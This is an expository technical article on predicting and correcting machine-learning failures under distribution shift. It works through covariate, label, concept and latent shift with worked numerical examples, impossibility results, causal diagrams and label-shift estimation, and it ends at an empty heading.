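# Predicting when learning systems fail because unseen variables or labels have changed

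## Inputs, labels and the variables a system never sees

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to examples that pair an input, written X, with its correct answer, called a label and written Y. The pair might be a chest X-ray and a diagnosis, or a household's details and whether it receives food stamps. The conditions that produced the training examples are called the source, and the conditions in which people later use the predictor are called the target. Ordinary training assumes that the two are alike, which makes accuracy on held-back source examples a fair estimate of accuracy in use. When source and target differ, which researchers call distribution shift, that estimate can be badly wrong. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, warns that current systems can fail silently in this way.

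A perceptual change alters how a situation appears in the input without changing the right answer, as when a camera photographs the same sofa from another angle. Such changes can greatly reduce a system's performance. Piratla cites a test in which an object detector's average precision on a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1 as the angle varied. But anyone who compares the pictures can see what changed.

Other differences do not show up in the inputs. A hidden variable, written U, is an unrecorded feature of the world that affects the label and perhaps the input, such as an eligibility rule, a patient's income, or the mix of jobs running on a computer. When U changes, a predictor can make wrong predictions on familiar kinds of input.

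### Four kinds of shift

Write P for probabilities in the source and Q for probabilities in the target. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y),

and the usual names for shifts say which factor moves.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, which statisticians call covariates, that leaves the relationship between inputs and labels unchanged: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). In credit card fraud detection, for example, where the pattern of purchases determines the label, the mix of purchases changes in the holiday season, but any particular pattern is as suspicious as before. The ideal rule stays the same, so the shift harms a predictor's performance only on inputs for which it learned that rule badly, typically those with few source examples.

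Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while the inputs belonging to each label keep their distribution, P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia predictor that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same predictor flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but it is more common in January. If the true rate did rise from 0.1% to 5%, then by Bayes' rule the odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray rose by a factor of about 53, so an X-ray that meant a 1% chance of pneumonia in August means a chance of roughly 35% in January.

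In concept shift, the probability of the label given the input changes, so P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of food stamps. American states apply different eligibility rules, so two households with identical details can have different labels if they live in different states.

Latent shift is a change in the distribution of a hidden variable U while the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y given U stays the same: P(U) ≠ Q(U), but P(X, Y | U) = Q(X, Y | U). *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) describes two hospitals that serve the same social groups in different proportions. Group membership affects both the patients' features and their outcomes, and neither hospital records it. Within each group, features and outcomes are distributed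 the same way at both hospitals.

These four categories can overlap. In the pneumonia example, label shift also changes P(Y | X), so it is a concept shift in the broad sense used here. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines concept shift more narrowly for problems in which the inputs determine the label, also requiring P(X) to stay fixed. Latent shift is a cause of changes in the distribution of X and Y, and the other three terms describe those changes.

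### How a hidden change reaches the data

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Three small diagrams show which other distributions change when P(U) changes. Reddy et al. and Alabdulmohsin et al. both use versions of these diagrams.

| Diagram | What moves when P(U) changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U → X → Y | the inputs, and through them the labels | Y given X | covariate shift |
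| U → Y → X | the labels, and through them the inputs | X given Y | label shift |
| U → X, U → Y, X → Y | in general, everything observed | only X and Y given U | latent shift, seen as concept shift |

In the first diagram, U affects Y only through X. The input distribution is a weighted average over the hidden conditions, P(X) = Σ P(u) P(X | u), so P(X) can change when the weights P(u) change. But P(Y | X) stays the same, because U adds no information about Y once X is known. In the second diagram, X and Y swap roles, so P(Y) can change while P(X | Y) stays the same.

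In the third, X no longer screens Y off from U, and the probability of the label given the input is itself an average over hidden conditions:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) P(u | X).

P(Y | X) is an average of P(Y | X, u) over the unseen variable u, weighted by P(u | X). If those weights change between source and target, the same input can have a different answer. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use this to derive the error from wrongly assuming covariate shift and applying the source P(Y | X) to the target. The error is Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) [P(u | X) − Q(u | X)], where P is the source distribution and Q is the target distribution, and more source data does not reduce it.

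The phrase "U affects only Y" is ambiguous unless we know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If Y is a disease and X its symptoms, a change in U that directly affects only the disease produces label shift, and the distribution of symptoms changes too. If X instead helps determine Y, then X and U are both causes of Y, as in the third diagram without the arrow from U to X, and a change in U alters P(Y | X) but not P(X).

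### A coin and a switch

In the simplest case of this kind, the input X is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and U is a hidden switch independent of X. The label Y equals X when the switch is off and 1 − X when it is on. The switch is on in 10% of the training cases and in 70% of later ones.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and picks the rule with the smallest average error. Here that rule is "Y equals X", which is right exactly when the switch is off.

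| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on | 10% | 70% |
| X is 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Y is 1 | 50% | 50% |
| "Y equals X" is right | 90% | 30% |

The inputs and the labels each have the same distribution as before, and only the pairing between them has changed. Anything computed from the inputs alone also keeps its distribution, including the predictor's output. The predictor still answers 1 half the time, and if its confidence was 90% in August, it is still 90% in January. The formula for the gap gives 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is the 60-point loss in accuracy.

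The source data don't reveal that there is a switch, either. A hidden switch that is on in one case out of ten produces the same examples as a world in which Y equals X and a careless clerk gets a tenth of the labels wrong. Even a million training cases would not show which explanation is right, because the two predict different data only when the switch starts being on more or less often.

Suppose we add to the input a string of digits with no bearing on Y, and make those digits far noisier in the target without altering the switch. Every comparison of source and target inputs now shows a large change, but accuracy stays at 90% because the rule ignores the digits. Such noise could still hurt a real network, which may well have learned to use something irrelevant, as the sofa detector's trouble with camera angles suggests. The size of the visible change therefore doesn't indicate, on its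 own, how much accuracy will fall.

Real systems have had much the same structure as this artificial example. Widmer and Kubat (1994), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, describe a program that learned to move work between the computers of a cluster. Whether a machine was overloaded depended on the mix of disk, processor and memory demands. The program's only inputs were the queue lengths, and the same length could indicate overload under one workload but not under another.

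### Where a change can be seen

What anyone can do about a hidden change depends heavily on where it leaves a trace, and three situations recur throughout the subject.

Sometimes the change is visible in the inputs. In the pneumonia example, the predictor is fixed, so the jump from 0.1% to 5% must come from a change in the incoming X-rays.

Sometimes a change in a hidden variable shows up only in information outside the system's inputs, such as a copy of each state's food stamp rules or a lamp with a loose connection to a hidden switch. A recorded variable that carries noisy information about a hidden one is called a proxy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest a patient's region as a proxy for income. Under suitable conditions, proxies make it possible to correct for the change as well as detect it.

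Sometimes the change is visible only in the labels, as in the example of the coin and switch. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) describes another case, in which a reader's interests change while the supply of news articles stays the same. Nobody notices the change until the reader starts ignoring the recommendations.

According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a monitor without labels can detect only shifts that change P(X), whether or not P(Y | X) also changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) makes the weaker claim that detecting changes in P(Y | X) "typically" requires labels. Inputs alone provably cannot reveal every such change, because different joint distributions can have exactly the same input distribution, as Tasche (2023) points out.

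This division comes with two cautions. First, when P(X) and P(Y | X) change together, the change is visible in the inputs, but its effect on the answers may not be. Second, how visible a change is depends on what people record. If they log the position of the switch, the coin example moves from the third situation to the second. If they feed that position to the predictor as part of X, it moves to the first.

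### Three ways for labels to change

"The labels have changed" can also mean three different things, and the remedies have little in common.

Labels can come in new proportions, as in the pneumonia outbreak. The source then still holds good examples of everything, in the wrong amounts.

The target data can also contain new classes, which are labels that never occur in the training data. For example, a malware classifier trained only on trojans and ransomware may be given a program that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines. If new classes make up a share r of the target, a predictor that can only output the old labels cannot exceed an accuracy of 1 − r, however accurate it is on the rest. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because their method requires every class in the target to have occurred in training.

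Labels can also keep their names while their definitions change. In Widmer and Kubat's example, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Similarly, when a legislature lowers the income limit for eligibility, some households labeled eligible in the training data no longer qualify. Their old labels are wrong under the new definition, and collecting more examples labeled under the old one doesn't help.

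### From hidden contexts to dataset shift

An early paper on this question, *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986), uses rain as an example. A falling barometer is a fairly good sign of rain, but for months after a volcanic eruption, good indicators may become poor and poor ones good. When a prediction fails, a learner has to decide whether the failure is due to noise or is the start of what Schlimmer and Granger called concept drift. They tested their program, STAGGER, on a concept whose definition they changed twice, from "red and squarish" to "small or circular" and then to "blue or green". Its performance dropped immediately after each change and recovered as it learned the new definition.

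Widmer and Kubat explained this by a hidden context, U in the notation above. Their programs learned only from a window of recent examples. One version cut the window by a fifth when accuracy fell sharply, and another stored old rules in case an earlier context returned. These methods rely on plentiful labels, because in this setting the correct answer arrives immediately after every prediction. Even then, the changes must be limited for a learner to keep up. Widmer and Kubat cite Helmbold and Long for the extreme case, in which a concept jumps at random between "always yes" and "always no" and no learner can follow it.

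The name "dataset shift" dates from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009). The term covers any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that the vocabulary was inconsistent. For example, one published definition of covariate shift had P(Y | X) changing, while others had it fixed. Their revised terminology is the basis of most current usage. They set aside cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change, because such cases are rarer and so hard that they considered them, for the time being, "impossible to solve".

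Reddy and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of how common these cases are. They argue that hidden variables usually influence both inputs and labels, so several kinds of shift can occur at once, and that the simple cases depend on causal assumptions that often fail. Only evidence from real datasets can show how often they fail. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues have since solved one version of the problem described as "impossible", but their solution needs extra measurements in the source and requires that every hidden group in the target also occur in the source.

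*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) separates drift in the distribution of unobserved background variables from drift in the mechanisms by which one variable affects another. The coin and switch example is the first kind only because the switch was already on in a tenth of the training cases. If the switch had never been on, the target would contain a mechanism that appears in no source example, and there would be no old proportions to adjust.

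The first task is to predict the failure, which means estimating, before the labels arrive, how accurate a given predictor will be in the target, or at least whether it will get much worse. The second is to generalise despite the change, which means finding a predictor that does well in the target. Success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second. Someone who knows that the switch will be on in 70% of cases can forecast exactly how far accuracy will drop, to 30%, and can reverse the rule to reach 70%, but the remaining errors will persist until somebody records the switch.

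## What theory allows: the limits of inputs alone, and what outside knowledge adds

Anyone who has the predictor, all the source data and an unlimited supply of unlabelled target inputs still cannot work out how accurate the predictor in the coin example is. To see why, compare two possible targets: one in which the hidden switch stays on in 10% of cases and the rule "Y equals X" keeps its 90% accuracy, and one in which the switch is on in 70% of cases and accuracy is 30%. The proof has three steps:

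1. The inputs are fair coin flips in both targets, so unlabelled samples from the two have the same distribution.
2. A method of estimating accuracy turns the source data, the predictor and those samples into a number. Its material is the same in both targets, so its estimate, call it *a*, is the same too.
3. The distance from *a* to 0.9 and the distance from *a* to 0.3 add up to at least 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more.

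Every method is therefore off by at least 30 points in at least one of the two targets. The safest answer is 60%, which is off by exactly 30 points in both. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two targets still add up to at least 60 points. A larger sample doesn't help either, because the argument holds for any sample size. Whenever two targets share their inputs, the unavoidable error is half the difference between their accuracies.

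The same argument applies to choosing a predictor. The coin allows only four fixed rules: copy X, reverse X, always answer 0 and always answer 1. If the switch is on in 70% of cases, copying is 40 points worse than reversing. If it is on in 10%, reversing is 80 points worse than copying, and a constant answer is 40 points worse than copying. Without further information, whichever rule we choose could be at least 40 points worse than the best one.

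Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general result about when target accuracy can be determined. An analyst who knows the source distribution P(X, Y) and the target input distribution Q(X) exactly can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and the analyst's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible Q(Y | X). If only one is possible, the analyst can compute the accuracy by averaging over Q(X). If two are possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and the analyst cannot tell which is true. One such classifier outputs, for each input, the label whose probability under one version exceeds its probability under the other by the most.

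The theorem rules out a method that works for every classifier, but some particular classifiers may still be easy to assess. In the coin example, a classifier that always answers 1 is right half the time whatever the switch does.

### One set of inputs, several explanations

Even when only a few kinds of shift are possible, it may be impossible to tell whether a system has failed. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Diagnoses based on the test are right 90% of the time, and 26% of the results are positive. Later, half of the results are positive.

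Under label shift, the disease has spread to 50% of patients, the test works as before, and accuracy is still 90%. Under covariate shift, a positive test still means a 69% chance of disease and a negative test a 3% chance. In that case, only 36% of patients are ill, and accuracy has dropped to 83%. Garg and colleagues prove the same point for inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves, where any method that gives the right error under covariate shift gives the wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. They acknowledge that their own practical estimator must also fail on some shifts.

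Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyses a family that contains both kinds of shift. In a factorizable joint shift, the target probability of each pair is the source probability multiplied by one factor that depends only on the input and another that depends only on the label:

Q(x, y) = P(x, y) h(x) g(y).

A shift in this family is a covariate shift when g is constant and a label shift when h is constant. Every shift in the family amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Tasche assumes throughout that anything impossible in the source is also impossible in the target. Even under this assumption, the target inputs alone do not determine which shift in the family has occurred.

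In a worked example, the label is a number that follows a bell curve, and the input has two possible values. The share of inputs with the first value rises from about 16% to 40%. Tasche assumed label shift and ran an iterative algorithm from three starting guesses. Each run reproduced the 40% almost perfectly, but the three resulting label distributions were clearly different from each other and from the one obtained by assuming covariate shift.

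The coin example falls outside this family because the switch changes the odds ratio between X and Y. Factors that each depend on X alone or Y alone leave that ratio unchanged.

Inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. If the inputs from each of two classes follow a bell curve, changing the class proportions can never produce three humps, so three humps in the target inputs would refute label shift. But a good fit doesn't confirm the assumption, as Tasche's three runs show.

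### What covariate shift does not guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied the second task, finding a predictor that does well in the target. Domain adaptation means learning from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. An earlier theorem had given an upper limit for every rule f in the class from which the learner chooses:

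target error(f) ≤ source error(f) + d + λ.

Here d measures the difference between the two input distributions relative to that class. It is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any region on which two of the rules disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate d. But λ depends on the target labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable", since estimating it usually takes at least some labelled target data. In the coin example, d is 0 because the inputs do not change. The best compromise is "Y equals X", with errors of 0.1 and 0.7, so λ is 0.8. The limit on the target error is then 0.9, which is true but of little use. The entire effect of the switch is in λ, which nobody can compute in advance.

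If d and λ are both small, ordinary training succeeds. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. For the case in which d is small and λ is not, they place closely spaced points on a line. Source inputs, all labelled 0, fall only on the odd-numbered points, and target inputs fall only on the even-numbered ones. The learner chooses among threshold rules, which assign 1 to inputs below some cut-off and 0 to those above it. Every interval holds nearly the same share of source and target inputs, so d is tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially because no input occurs in both the source and the target.

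Every even point could have the label 1 in one target and the label 0 in another. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so any answer it gives at an even point is right in one target and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. Yet in each target some threshold rule makes no errors. The theorem shows that for every learning algorithm and every sample size, there is a labelling on which the error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. A similar construction, with the target inputs confined to a narrow strip, shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either.

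Garg and colleagues list covariate shift among the assumptions that make accuracy estimable. This is compatible with Ben-David and colleagues' result because the two settings differ. Garg and colleagues give the analyst exact distributions and require every target input to be possible in the source. Ben-David and colleagues give the learner finite samples from a domain so large that the same input seldom appears twice. No two X-rays are identical, for example, so assuming that the same input has the same answer in source and target helps very little unless similar inputs also have similar answers. Later theory adds this smoothness as a separate assumption, and in practice much of what people credit to covariate shift depends on it.

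The usual repair under covariate shift is to reweight the source examples so that their inputs match those of the target. Ben-David and colleagues built two cases in which a learner sees the same data but reweighting has opposite effects. In both, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and are labelled 1, except in a band shortly before the right-hand end, where they are labelled 0. Target inputs all come from the short strip beyond that band. A threshold rule fitted to the raw source data switches from 1 to 0 at the start of the band, so it predicts 0 throughout the strip. A rule fitted to the reweighted data predicts 1 there. Reweighting therefore cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

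Contrary to a common belief, a model can still fail on the target when its representation has the same distribution in source and target and its source error is low. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample. In a simpler case, the source inputs are 1 and 2, with labels 0 and 1, and the target inputs are 3 and 4, with labels 1 and 0. Merging 3 with 1 and 4 with 2 makes the distributions identical but every target answer wrong. Merging 3 with 2 and 4 with 1 also makes the distributions identical and gets every answer right, but the unlabelled inputs provide no basis for choosing it over the first.

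### Waiting for the labels

When the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same and nobody records a proxy, only labels can reveal a change. A large change takes few labels to detect. Suppose an operator of the coin predictor checks batches of 20 labelled cases and raises an alarm at 8 or more errors. If the switch is still on in 10% of cases, fewer than 0.1% of batches set off a false alarm. If it is on in 70%, fewer than 0.2% of batches fail to set off the alarm. Small changes take far more labels. An operator who tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss needs about 2,000 labels to tell an error rate of 12% from one of 10%.

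When a change is large, the delay in receiving labels usually matters more than the number of labels. With 100 predictions a day and labels that arrive 30 days late, the coin predictor makes about 1,800 extra errors before the first informative label arrives. Late labels also reflect the switch's position a month earlier, and it may have moved since. Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

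### Marking the mechanisms that may change

Doing better before the labels arrive requires knowledge that the inputs do not contain. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) start from what a modeller knows about how the data are generated. They represent this knowledge in a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with extra nodes marked S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism producing that variable may differ arbitrarily from one place to another. The mechanisms for all other variables stay the same.

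In their example, a hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K), which nobody recorded, raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Prescribing policies differ between hospitals (S). The arrows are K → T, K → A, T → C, A → C and S → A.

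A predictor that uses variables Z is stable if T is independent of S given Z, that is, if P(T | Z) = P(T | Z, S). We can check this by tracing each path between S and T, ignoring the direction of the arrows. At a variable where two arrowheads meet, such as A in S → A ← K, the path is closed unless the predictor uses that variable or one of its effects. At any other variable, the path is closed only if the predictor uses that variable. Being closed at one variable is enough to close the whole path, and the predictor is stable if all paths are closed.

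| Variables used | Open paths between S and T | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | yes |
| aspirin | S → A ← K → T | no |
| chest pain | S → A → C ← T, and S → A ← K → T | no |
| both | S → A ← K → T | no |

Only a predictor that ignores both variables and gives every patient the average risk passes the test.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong with the others. Suppose 20% of patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, so aspirin use is a sign of smoking there. Two thirds of its aspirin users smoke, and 7% have cancer. A second hospital prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, so its aspirin users have the average cancer risk, 2.8%.

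Subbaswamy and colleagues don't settle for the average risk. Their method, graph surgery, imagines that someone had assigned aspirin directly, which deletes every arrow into A and cuts S off from the rest of the diagram. The resulting predictor is

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) P(C | T, A),

where do(A) stands for the imagined assignment. It uses aspirin to interpret the chest pain and ignores it as a clue to smoking.

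To continue the example, suppose aspirin halves the rate of chest pain, from 60% to 30% in patients with lung cancer and from 10% to 5% in the others. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, a model trained in the ordinary way on the first hospital's data estimates a 31% risk of cancer. Graph surgery gives an estimate of 15%, which is correct for the second hospital. The correct figure for the first hospital is 31%, so the stable predictor is less accurate there than the ordinary model. When the diagram includes hidden variables, the source data do not always determine the distribution that graph surgery needs. An algorithm checks whether they do.

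Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, had earlier tried another way of keeping some of the information. In their example, meningitis lowers blood pressure, and so do the beta blockers that doctors prescribe to smokers with heart disease. Their method estimates what a patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug, and predicts from that. It assumes that the influences on blood pressure add up without interacting, which graph surgery does not. In tests on simulated and real data, their models lost some accuracy on the training data but often did better in the target.

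The diagram generally has to come from someone who knows the field. If that person leaves out an S arrow, a predictor can pass the test and still fail. For example, if hospitals also differ in how they record chest pain, then P(C | T, A) also varies between hospitals, and data from a single hospital would not show it. An unnecessary S arrow is less dangerous because the resulting loss of accuracy shows up on source data.

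A causal diagram with a misplaced arrow can lead to worse predictions than no diagram. If the prescribing policy stays the same but the share of smokers rises from 20% to 50%, the risk among aspirin users becomes 9%. A predictor that uses aspirin still gives 7%, while one that discards it for stability gives 2.8%. In recent experiments, ordinary training often rivals or beats methods designed for stability, and results improve when the predictor uses all the available inputs, including those that do not cause the label. Reddy and colleagues attribute this puzzling pattern to hidden variables like smoking in the aspirin example.

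In the coin example, U is unrecorded, so the path S → U → Y stays open whichever inputs the predictor uses. The diagram therefore shows that the predictor is unstable, but it doesn't provide a remedy or show how much accuracy the predictor could lose.

### Capping the hidden change

Unlike a diagram, a numerical limit on how often the switch is on can narrow the range of possible accuracies. If the switch is on in at most 30% of target cases, the rule "Y equals X" is between 70% and 100% accurate, so an estimate of 85% is off by at most 15 points.

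A similar guarantee is available even to someone who doesn't know what the hidden variable is. Under latent shift, a predictor's error rate within each hidden condition stays the same, and only the proportions of the conditions change. If no condition becomes more than c times as common as it was in the source, then

target error = Σ Q(u) error(u) ≤ c Σ P(u) error(u) = c × source error.

In the coin example, a rise from 10% to 30% makes c equal to 3, so the limit on the error is three times the source error of 10%, or 30%. A rise to 70% makes c equal to 7 and the limit 70%, which is exactly the error that occurs. The guarantee does not hold if the target contains a condition that never occurred in the source, because no finite c covers it.

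Someone has to choose the cap, and they can't infer it from the unlabelled inputs. Past records of the hidden variable would be the best basis, but they rarely exist. If the cap is 30% and the switch is really on in 70% of cases, accuracy is 30% instead of the guaranteed 70%, and this error can't be detected from the inputs. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the same objection to methods that train for shifts up to a size chosen in advance, which guarantee nothing for larger shifts. For safety-critical uses, they prefer predictors that are stable under shifts of any size.

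A cap that is too loose also reduces accuracy. If the switch might be on in up to 70% of cases, copying X guarantees only 30% accuracy, while a constant answer guarantees 50%, so someone who trains for the worst case will ignore X. If the switch then stays at 10%, they will get 50% accuracy when copying X would have given them 90%.

### Omitted variables in language models

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies a bound of this kind to text. It divides a shift into an observable part, which a model can detect in the text, and an unobservable part. The unobservable part consists of information outside the text, such as the attributes of the people who wrote or labelled it, and information that a human reader would notice in the text but that is lost when the model turns the text into a list of numbers.

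The usual correction for a shift estimates the average loss in the target from two ingredients. One is a set of weights that make the source examples resemble the target, and the other is a model that predicts the loss on each example. The estimate is right if either ingredient is right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. In practice both ingredients rely on the model's representation of the text, and Lin and colleagues call these the "short" versions. The "long" versions would also use the full text and the external variables. The squared gap between the short and long estimates has an upper limit:

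|short estimate − long estimate|² ≤ ρ² C_Y² C_D² σ² ν².

The data determine σ², the average squared error of the short model's loss predictions, and ν², the average squared short weight. The other three quantities depend on the omitted variables. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that these variables would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which they would raise the average squared weight. ρ measures how closely the resulting changes in the loss predictions and the weights are correlated. The worst-case loss is the usual corrected estimate plus ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

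This formula is exact for the coin. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. The inputs do not change, so every short weight is 1, and ν = 1. The short model can only predict the average loss of 0.1, which leaves σ = 0.3. The switch explains all the remaining variation, so C_Y = 1. The correct weights are 7 with the switch on and 1/3 with it off. Their average square is 5, compared with 1 for the short weights, so C_D = √(5 − 1) = 2. The two gaps are perfectly correlated, so ρ = 1. The product is 0.6, which equals the full 60-point drop in accuracy. A cap of 30% on the switch gives C_D = 2/3 and a product of 0.2, which again guarantees an accuracy of at least 70%.

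Lin and colleagues first tested the bound on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a public problem set that the model had probably seen in training. The targets were two altered versions, one with surface changes such as different numbers and one with changes to the underlying logic. The usual correction overestimated performance on both, and by more when the logic had changed. As the assumed strength of the omitted variables rose, the worst-case estimate came to match the true performance. The researchers used the target labels to find the matching strength, so they measured it after the fact rather than forecasting it.

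They repeated the measurement using several models to supply the weights and loss predictions. Omitted variables were much stronger for the problems with altered logic than for those with surface changes. GPT-4.1 was the least affected. Most of the simpler text models gave values of ν² near 1, the value for two identical distributions, so they missed a real difference.

Lin and colleagues also trained predictors to minimise the worst-case loss. In a partly artificial test, they trained on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of office products. They generated the labels from ten known features of the text, then withheld some of those features at random. Because they knew what was missing, they could set the bound correctly. Over 100 runs, the method's advantage over the usual correction grew with the strength of the missing features.

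For real labels, the researchers had to guess the product ρ C_Y C_D, so they tried 11 values for each dataset. One task was to predict how positive readers find a sentence. The model was trained on sentences that their writers meant as positive and tested on sentences meant as negative. The gain over the usual correction was greatest when the product was about 0.8. The other task was to recognise hate speech, with training comments from Reddit and test comments from the social network Gab, and the gain was greatest at about 0.06. In both tasks, performance declined at higher values because the training had become too pessimistic.

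The best setting for one task was thus about 13 times the best setting for the other, and finding either required target labels. When those labels are unavailable, Lin and colleagues suggest setting a benchmark by removing features that the model has, or comparing its representation with a richer one, to see how much the missing information matters. This gives a sense of scale, but an unrecorded variable may matter far more than any recorded one. The method also assumes that the text and the omitted variables together predict the loss equally well in source and target, and that every combination of them in the target also occurs in the source.

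## Changed label proportions and classes absent from training

When only the proportions of the labels change, which is called label shift, unlabelled inputs are enough to measure the change and correct for it. The inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, so a fixed predictor makes the same mistakes on each class at the same rates. A test that flagged 90% of ill patients in August still flags 90% of them in January, however many patients are ill.

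Lipton and colleagues use those rates to recover the new proportions. Write Ŷ for the prediction. The share of target cases that receive answer i is

Q(Ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P(Ŷ = i | Y = j) Q(Y = j).

Counting the predictor's answers on unlabelled target inputs gives the left side. The rates P(Ŷ = i | Y = j), which form the predictor's confusion matrix, come from held-out source examples. The only unknowns are then the proportions Q(Y = j), with one equation for each possible answer.

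Suppose a test flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives, and it flags 55% of target cases. If a share π of those cases is positive, then

0.55 = 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π),

so π = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%. The raw flag rate can mislead in either direction. Here it is 5 points too high, but if 90% of cases were positive, the test would flag only 83%. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published an earlier form of this estimator, for screening tests, in 1966.

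### When the equations have no unique answer

A test that flags 20% of positives and 20% of negatives flags 20% of any population, so prevalence cannot be estimated from its flag rate. The denominator in the formula is then zero. With more than two classes, the same problem arises whenever the predictor's answers on one class are distributed like a weighted mixture of its answers on others, most simply when it cannot tell two classes apart. In that case, the confusion matrix has no inverse.

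The estimate is also unreliable when the test barely separates the classes. If the test flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives, an error of 1 point in the overall flag rate moves the estimated share of positives by 1.4 points. If it flags 52% of positives and 48% of negatives, the same error moves the estimate by 25 points. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predictor's probabilities instead of its single best answers, which helps when a rare class is never the best answer. Alternatively, they suggest merging the classes that the predictor confuses and estimating only their combined share.

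Tasche's three conflicting answers for a numerical label have a similar cause. An input with two possible values gives only one independent equation, which is not enough to determine a whole distribution of labels.

The estimate also depends on the test's error rates staying the same. Suppose prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner raises the share of healthy patients that the test flags from 20% to 30%. The test then flags 36% of all patients, and the formula returns a plausible but wrong prevalence of 23%. A flag rate of 95% would reveal a problem, because it implies a prevalence of 107%. When the inputs are richer than a single test result, Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the source inputs to match the estimated label proportions and checking whether they then resemble the target inputs. If doctors have redefined the disease, the old error rates were measured for a different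 label.

### Correcting the predictor

The correction uses the ratios w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). If 10% of source cases were positive and 50% of target cases are, positives get a weight of 5 and negatives a weight of 5/9. One option is to retrain the predictor with each source example counted that many times. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, warn that this can work badly for very large neural networks. The other option leaves the predictor alone and adjusts its probabilities:

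Q(y | x) = w(y) P(y | x) / Σ w(y′) P(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. In the source, a flagged patient had a 33% chance of being ill, so the most accurate rule was to ignore the test and call everyone healthy, which was right 90% of the time. In the target, that rule is right only 50% of the time. The adjustment raises a flagged patient's chance to 82%, the best rule now follows the test, and accuracy is 85%.

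Sampling error can make the estimated weights of rare classes negative, so Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. They recommend correcting a predictor only after a statistical test has found a shift, because a correction fitted to noise can make a good predictor worse. Their test compares the distributions of predictions on source and target data. When they removed half of one digit's examples from the training data in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their test detected the change more reliably than a standard test that compared the images themselves.

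Accuracy under label shift is just as easy to forecast. It is the average of the predictor's recalls on each class (the share of that class it gets right), weighted by the new class proportions, so it can never fall below the lowest recall. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) uses this bound in designing its method. Someone who follows the test above is right at least 80% of the time at any prevalence, while the accuracy of someone who calls everyone healthy can fall to zero, because their recall on ill patients is zero.

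### Maximum likelihood and calibration

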